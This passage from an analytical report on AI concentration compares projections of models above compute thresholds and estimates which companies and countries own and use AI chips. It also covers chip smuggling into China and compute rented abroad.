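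| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

The counts grow by more models each year, but their percentage growth slows. They are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate, because the AI Act would not cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, for example, and it might cover a company that modifies someone else's model.

The projected count under a relative threshold stays nearly constant. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run is 14 in 2025, 15 in 2026, 16 in 2027 and 15 in 2028, although the interval for 2028 is wide, from 7 to 35. Narrowing the margin to a factor of about 3 gives 6 to 8 models a year, and widening it to a factor of about 32 gives 20 to 24.

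This stability follows from the method. If T is the year's training compute and s is the top-one share, the top band receives about 0.9 × T, and a typical model in it receives about 0.32 × s × T. Dividing the first by the second gives about 2.8/s models, regardless of T. With a share of 16 per cent, the middle of the assumed range, that is about 18 models. Kumar and Manning used the same range of shares for all four years, so the number near the frontier had to stay roughly constant. A forecast in which one developer pulled away would need a top-one share that rises over time.

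In a check on 2020 to 2023, all 24 observed counts fell within the method's 90 per cent intervals. The check is less demanding than this result suggests, because the parameters came partly from the same years, and in four of the 24 cases both the observed count and the whole interval were zero. Some intervals are also very wide. For 2021, the method gave a median of 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with an interval of 5 to 34, and the observed count was 19.

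Other reasonable assumptions change the results substantially. Weighting the two growth rates equally raises the median number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 from 81 to 101, while cutting the historical rate's weight to a tenth lowers it to 64. Kumar and Manning also tried to correct for small models missing from the database by shifting compute towards smaller models. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median number of models above 10^25 rises from 165 to 359.

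They also tested a much larger training share from Epoch AI's GATE projection, with 90 per cent of compute going to training in 2025 and 70 per cent from 2026. With these shares, the published median number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 is 105. However, the paper prints the same table of results for a test of k between 0.7 and 0.9, so one of the two tables is probably a copying error.

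### Why the two projections differ

The gap between 47 and 80 models comes mainly from how many models fall below the frontier, and how far below. The height of the frontier contributes less, since the first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2028 in both projections on the central assumptions.

Epoch AI projects the number of notable models from past releases and considers their total compute needs only in the power check at the end. Most of the models in the historical histogram used far less compute than the largest run. Kumar and Manning instead derive the number of models by dividing up the compute. Because 90 per cent of it goes to the top band, there is only enough left for a few models in the middle.

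In 2027, Epoch AI's median count of models above 10^26 grows by about 50. Working back from 11 models near the largest run in 2030, at growth of 11 per cent a year, gives about 8 in 2027, so more than 40 of the 50 would be further below the largest run. Kumar and Manning's median count grows by only 23 that year, but they expect 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run. Comparing only the threshold counts would therefore suggest that Epoch AI expects less concentration than Kumar and Manning do, even though its median scenario has half as many models near the frontier.

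The agreement between the two in the early years is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same database, with the same notability rules and missing values. An error in the database would affect both.

### From models to developers

Epoch AI's conservative scenario shows that a threshold count can reveal little about concentration. In it, only one or two developers keep investing at the frontier and three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, yet 61 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

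They do so because 10^26 FLOP keeps getting cheaper. At the H100 prices used above, completing a training run of that size in 100 days takes about $830 million of hardware. If speed per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, hardware costing about $220 million could do the same five years later. The largest cluster in the conservative scenario costs more than a hundred times as much. A company that can afford only the smaller cluster adds to the count but can't compete with the leader.

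A count of 61 models also doesn't show how many companies trained them. Three developers that each train four models a year would produce 60 in five years. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in the mid-2025 tally came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, 61 models would come from about 22 developers. But the ratio tends to rise as established developers add new models to a cumulative count, so 22 is probably too high. It would also include every developer that had ever passed 10^26 FLOP, even in a scenario where only one or two could build the best systems.

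Neither projection can show whether the frontier will become more concentrated, because both take concentration as an input. Epoch AI's projection uses the number of models near the largest run, and Kumar and Manning's uses the top-one share. Epoch AI lists as future work a forecast of the number of developers, which would show how competitive AI development will become.

### How the projections have held up

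In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. This was slightly too early, since the first model known to have passed that threshold, Grok 3, came out in February 2025.

Epoch AI projected 10 models above 10^26 by the end of 2025, and Kumar and Manning projected 7. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two, and Grok 4 followed that July. A total of three would be at the very bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. If the unofficial estimates for GPT-4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are right, the count is at least six, which is close to Kumar and Manning's median but still below Epoch AI's projection. Both central projections were probably somewhat high, though a few more undisclosed training runs would be enough to reverse that conclusion.

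Some of the shortfall may be real, because both projections rest on patterns from a period when developers improved their models mostly by making pre-training runs larger. GPT-5 broke with that pattern and very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had called the effect of such changes on training compute an open question.

The projections for the start of 2027, 30 and 24 models, are harder to check. Reaching them would take about 20 new models in 2026 on Epoch AI's figures and 17 on Kumar and Manning's. That could mean five developers each completing three or four separate training runs above 10^26, because releases that share a base model count only once. Yet in September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known run.

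Slow data entry is unlikely to explain this. Epoch AI says major models generally enter the database within two weeks of release. But charts of training compute in its online explorer omit models that have no compute estimate, even if they are in the database. Both projections are also based on models with known or estimated compute, which made up 44 of 70 notable base models in 2023. If that fraction falls, the visible count will be lower than projected even if developers train as many large models as predicted.

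Kumar and Manning's forecast looks better at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, where there are more estimates. The database had 24 models above that threshold at the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. At the same pace, it would have had 42 by the end of 2025, compared with their median forecast of 45.

The mid-2025 list also allows a rough check on the number of models near the largest run. Five models from that year had estimates of at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 3's compute: Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to six. Epoch AI's median trend implies six or seven for the whole of 2025, and Kumar and Manning's median is 14, with an interval of 7 to 25. The true number was probably higher than six, because the list has no estimates for several other 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's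 Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six models came from four developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google would be a fifth if Gemini 2.5 Pro also met the threshold.

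## Which companies own and use AI chips

Training a model near the frontier requires a very large number of AI chips, so another way to measure concentration is to find out who has them. In one respect chips are easier to track than models, because most of the big chip designers are listed companies that must publish their revenue.

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip towards the cloud company that owns it, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts it towards the developer that rents it.

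### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's ownership figures start with the number of chips each designer has sold, which it estimates mainly from revenue and average chip prices. It then assigns those chips to owners, as its *Methodology* explains. When a company designs chips for itself, Epoch AI assigns all of them to that company, as with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and doesn't publish what each of them buys.

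Nvidia sometimes gives its largest customers' combined share of its data-centre revenue. For much of 2025, it attributed about half to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to five companies, presumably the same four plus Meta.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's revenue as of January 2025. About 88 per cent of that revenue came from data centres, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21 per cent. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, Meta 224,000 and Google 169,000.

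Analysts' figures were scarcer for 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the older shares to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of about 11 per cent, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised the share to about 13 per cent.

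The last step converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, pay roughly 5 to 10 per cent less than other customers. If they buy a fraction h of the chips at a discount d, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at one half and d at 10 per cent, the factor is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06.

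Epoch AI estimates xAI's and CoreWeave's chip holdings from the capacity of their data centres instead. CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for installation. The estimate of its working chips implies revenue of about $4.9 billion for the year, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. Few of the other ownership figures have such a direct check.

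About a quarter of Nvidia's compute remains in a category called "Other", which is probably mostly smaller neoclouds. Because "Other" is a remainder, mistakes elsewhere can end up in it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), until April 2026 the dataset counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The error added about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent, to the world total.

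### Five companies with 71 per cent

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In an earlier version of Epoch's figures, the share rose from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds. The double counting of Oracle's chips would explain most of the difference, since two-thirds of a total that is 5 per cent too high is about 70 per cent of the correct total.

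Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 14 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about 5 million, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of those from its own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

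These were still the latest ownership shares in late November 2026, although the stock of chips had grown considerably. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or about half the capacity of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. But Google's share may not have risen accordingly, because Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, so the rule that every TPU belongs to Google may not hold for 2026.

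### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into H100e requires knowing which chips the electricity powered. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China shortly before.

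This gives about 148 Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) for every 100 newer Blackwell chips by the end of 2025.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, including its share of servers and networking | 1,453 watts | 2,090 watts |
| H100e per chip | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| H100e per megawatt | 688 | 1,210 |

Together those 248 chips draw about 424 kilowatts and provide 401 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts would support 1.80 million H100e. The full model also includes some older, less efficient A100 chips and allows for errors in the disclosed figure. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

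The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by capacity. Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts probably covers only the computing equipment, and gives a 10 per cent probability that it also includes cooling and the rest of the building. If it does, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e. A separate estimate supports the higher figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices corresponds to about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

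### The other large developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025, including compute for research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90 per cent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
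| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and DeepMind's estimated share of them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and the laboratory's estimated share of them |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of xAI's Colossus data centres |

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute. It was spread fairly evenly among them, with an effective number of developers of 4.5 out of a possible 5. These figures exclude Chinese developers. The uncertainty intervals are also too wide to tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had the most compute.

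Separating a laboratory's compute from its parent company's takes a lot of guesswork, as the estimate for DeepMind shows. Of the 5 million H100e that Google owned, about 3.4 million were probably in operation. Google has said that about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that 35 per cent of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. It assigns DeepMind 57 per cent of the other half, which also has to support products such as search and advertising. Google has published neither percentage. Their average, 46 per cent, gives DeepMind about 1.6 million of the 3.4 million H100e in operation.

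Meta splits its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory uses about half of Meta's working chips, with a plausible range from a third to four-fifths.

The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo to OpenAI's investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which may have influenced how it presented the number. Anthropic would have almost three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity by the memo's figure, yet it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. The chips Anthropic is known to have available don't settle the matter, but they rule out a very low figure, since a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e.

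Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models there, so the estimate for Anthropic includes them. The estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models on its platform, because OpenAI did not pay for them. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25 per cent, to nearly 2.2 million H100e.

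### Chips sold and chips in operation

In May 2026, Epoch AI published earlier estimates by its researcher Josh You in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. He estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used under half. He described these estimates as more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data.

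The range for OpenAI comes largely from the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that builds servers. That company still has to assemble and ship the servers, and the buyer has to install them. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of the year.

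When sales are growing quickly, even a short delay makes a large difference. Cumulative sales reached 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, up from about 16 million a quarter earlier and 12 million two quarters earlier. The table below applies each delay to the September estimates.

| Delay between sale and operation | World compute in operation | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | All five developers |
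|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 11% | 22% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 15% | 30% | 47% |

The table keeps the first three developers' estimates fixed because they are based mainly on data centres already in operation. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta start from chips their parent companies have bought, and a longer delay reduces these estimates too. The combined share of all five developers therefore rises more slowly than OpenAI's.

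With a delay of one quarter, the five largest owners hold nearly twice the share of compute that the five leading developers use. Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to systems for video, biology, robotics or recommendations. Some of it could move to the leading developers if they paid enough.

### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

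In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 280,000 H100s. The price for both was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025.

SpaceX, which had acquired xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI, still owned the chips. But if Colossus 1 had gone from xAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025, Anthropic's compute would have risen from 1.19 to 1.47 million H100e, while xAI's would have fallen from about 615,000 to 335,000. Anthropic would have had more than four times as much compute as xAI, up from about twice as much.

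xAI was expanding at the same time. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that xAI kept about 1.1 million of these, or somewhat less depending on how much of Colossus 2 went to Anthropic. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, although Google was the world's largest owner of AI compute and was itself renting chips to Anthropic.

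Such deals make historical comparisons difficult. In a table of record-breaking data centres, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even for September 2024 and February 2025, when xAI was using it. Calculating past shares from those labels would attribute to Anthropic chips it was not yet using.

### Two developers with most of the world's compute

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. To show where such a difference could lead, Epoch AI considers two developers, in effect OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year against threefold for the world. Their share after t years is

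20% × (4/3)^t

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The two leaders' share of compute doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years, and passes 80 per cent within five. Josh You calls this a naïve illustration, and it can't continue for long, because the share would exceed 100 per cent during the sixth year. Compute outside the two leaders would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only about 1.3-fold in the fifth. If all five large developers increased their compute fourfold a year from a starting share of 38 per cent, they would use the entire world supply in less than three and a half years.

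Small changes in the growth rates have large effects.

| Leaders' growth per year | World growth per year | Time for the leaders' share to double | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | Reaches 80% after three years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 years | 50% |
| 3.4-fold | 3-fold | 5.5 years | 37% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | Never | 20% |

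The 3.4-fold rate is Dean's *AI 2027* forecast for all AI compute. If the two leaders' compute grew at that rate, they would still have well under half of the world's compute after five years.

More recent data suggest that threefold a year slightly overstates the growth of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock tripled in 2025 and additions kept growing at that rate, the stock would grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

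In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Compute should grow faster than spending, since chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts would mean that its power capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, and its compute would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. These two developers' share of AI compute therefore looks likely to rise over the next year or two, although plans for 2027 may be delayed.

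### Limits on the leaders' growth

The two leaders' compute can grow faster than the world's total only while they can take compute from others. Cloud companies have already committed much of that compute under long contracts, and rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Anthropic was able to buy more compute despite these limits at least once, through its deal with SpaceX.

Once the leading companies use most of the world's compute, their compute can't grow much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that growing it fourfold a year would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers' capital spending will grow much more slowly, from $770 billion in 2026 to a little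 over $1 trillion in 2027.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so any further increase would have to come from reserves, borrowing or new investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Both can be true because a developer with fast-growing revenue can outbid other customers even when the total supply is growing more slowly. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

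The leaders' share could therefore still rise even if capital spending grew more slowly. They could also keep training new models, since the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if annual spending stays flat.

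## Each country's share of AI compute

A chip in Malaysia can belong to an American cloud company that rents it to a Chinese developer. Estimates of national shares of AI compute differ partly because they assign such a chip to different countries.

| Method | Date | What counts towards a country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census of known clusters | May 2025 | Clusters on its territory | about 75% | 15% |
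| Chip ownership | End of 2025 | Chips its companies own | at least 78% | just over 5% |
| Customs and production records | 2022 to October 2026 | Chips that end up on its territory | 72% | about 10% |

The methods roughly agree about the United States, but their figures for China differ by a factor of nearly three.

### Known clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced the census, a database that lists the location, owner and chips of each cluster (a group of networked AI chips). If a company has published only a site's power capacity, the researchers estimate the number of chips from that. They added up the performance of the operating clusters in each country to get the shares of 75 and 15 per cent. Epoch AI, which maintains the database, reports similar shares for May 2025.

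The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the result depends on how complete it was for each country. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. But the American figures were incomplete too, so China's true share could still be smaller than its share in the database. For example, if the database covered 15 per cent of American capacity and 22 per cent of Chinese capacity, China would appear to have a fifth as much compute as the United States when it really had a seventh, which is the ratio in the customs data.

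### Owners and customs records

The ownership data are based on chip sales, so they don't depend on locating data centres. Epoch AI groups all Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China into one category. China's share has fallen over time, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of computing power, at least on paper. Nvidia's official exports to China paused after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with earlier rules.

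American companies own at least 78 per cent of AI compute. The five hyperscalers own 71 per cent, CoreWeave about 4 per cent and xAI 3 per cent. The nationality of most other owners is unclear.

For the customs estimate, Epoch AI combined trade records with data on the chips that countries make for themselves. Raw trade figures would give very different shares, because customs codes identify AI chips only roughly. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses the code for processors. In 2023, more than half of the world's imports under that code went to Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and South Korea, and Hong Kong is a hub for re-exports.

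Many chips also cross borders inside servers, sometimes through a country that only assembles the servers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146 per cent in the year to June 2026, led by computer servers, while Mexico's server exports were also rising. Counting chips by the first country that imports them would credit Mexico with compute that ends up elsewhere.

Two countries can also report different amounts for the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Estimates based on the importing country's records can therefore include some smuggled chips, which may be one reason the customs data give China a higher share than the ownership data do.

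The customs shares imply an effective number of countries of about 1.9:

1 / (0.72² + 0.10²) = 1 / 0.528 = 1.89

This assumes that the other 18 per cent is spread across so many countries that their squared shares add almost nothing. If a single country held all of it, the result would be 1.8. The census shares give 1.7, and the ownership shares give between 1.1 and 1.6, depending on how much of the remaining 17 per cent is American.

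### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (90 per cent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

The researchers estimated the quantity from both ends of the trade. On the export side, they collected indictments and press reports about chips that had gone missing from legitimate supply chains. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nearly 90 per cent of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least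 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100e.

Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this rate. If 150,000 H100e of the reported chips reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's median estimate from the export side is 530,000.

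On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. The middle of their ranges for 2024 is roughly 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. They assume that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the figure to about 146,000. The number of chips per seller is little more than a guess, with a range of 204 to 12,000 a year. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

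Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the export side. The combined interval starts at 290,000, while the separate ones start at 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging narrows the interval like this if the errors on the two sides are independent. Here they may not be, because some of the same cases appear on both sides, so the lower end may be too high. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, because public allegations already account for that much.

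Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made an earlier estimate of the volume for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians with 90 per cent intervals.

| H100e smuggled into China | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
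| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), Zakaria | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), Zakaria | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47 per cent higher than Zakaria's in H100e but only 23 per cent higher in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in newer models, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips making up about half of those smuggled in 2025. The similarity of the estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled resale largely on the CNAS method.

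### Chips rented abroad

For several years, US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but did not clearly stop them from renting those chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap in the rules to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ten importers of AI chips. Because all three methods assign each chip to a country by its location or its owner, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count toward China's share.

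ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. Adding those chips to the ownership figure gives a similar result.

| What counts as Chinese | H100e | Share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic production | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
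| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

China's share can therefore be 5 or 14 per cent at the same date and in the same unit. The last row is the most relevant to who could train a frontier model, but it is also the least certain. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100e. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, though it describes the lower figure as more likely.

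ChinaTalk also published a check by Nick Corvino, who started from demand. He estimated that China's AI services need 237,000 H100e running continuously. If chips in service do useful work 55 per cent of the time, those services require 431,000 H100e, and training adds about 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are operating at any moment, which gives a total stock of 2.8 million H100e.

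The two ChinaTalk estimates agree closely, but the agreement depends on the 20 per cent assumption. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives a range from 5.6 million (at 10 per cent) down to 1.9 million (at 30 per cent).

The Institute for Progress has a higher and more recent estimate, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports as 4.6 million H100e available to China in 2026, including about 1 million through foreign clouds. Smuggled chips made up another fifth of the supply in the institute's breakdown, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

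Chinese companies may soon have less access to rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule on remote access that the US Department of Commerce released on 16 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese developers might still rent chips through middlemen in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

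### Gigawatts or H100-equivalents

The choice of unit can double China's share. *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and gives China 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts, but only about 5 per cent measured in H100 equivalents. The shares differ because the chips in Chinese data centres do less computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's estimates for three sites, in *Alibaba Zhangbei*, *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, show this when compared with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

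| Site or user | Main chips | Power for computing equipment | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| OpenAI, all sites | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | 1,900 MW | 1.74 million | 920 |

Zhangbei and Horinger use the same amount of power, but Horinger has 2.5 times as much compute. Gigawatts are useful for planning electricity grids, but using them to compare two countries overstates how much training the one with less efficient chips could do relative to the other.

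Chinese officials use a third unit, the petaflop, which here means 10^15 operations per second. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported that Inner Mongolia had 315,000 petaflops in May 2026, about a seventh of the national total. That implies roughly 2.2 million petaflops nationally, which equals 2.2 million H100e if the officials counted 16-bit operations and 1.1 million if they counted 8-bit operations. The total is therefore compatible with either of the first two rows of the table of Chinese compute.

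### Horinger and China's other large sites

Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the compute at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings, then calculated the electrical power from how much heat the units could remove. Four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts, and three of them are in operation. The site's electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, which suggests the power estimate is about right. The researchers used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside, and estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

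Horinger's compute grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. That is 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e. VNET's site at Ulanqab, which ByteDance may use, is larger than Horinger but has only about a tenth of Colossus 2's compute. The gap between the largest sites is therefore roughly the same size as the gap between the countries, which is sevenfold in the customs data and about fourteenfold in the ownership data.

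These sites are still large enough to train a big model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, Horinger's chips would take about six months to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known. Colossus 2 could do it in under two weeks. In practice Horinger would probably need longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

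Xataka's account of the Horinger study concludes that chips, more than electricity, limit China's data centres. The gap between buildings and chips is widest at Envision's campus in Ulanqab. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports a capacity of up to one million accelerators and one million petaflops, but these are design figures. Even if Envision filled the campus with accelerators, it would have only about 500,000 H100e at 8-bit precision, less than half of Colossus 2's compute in 2026.

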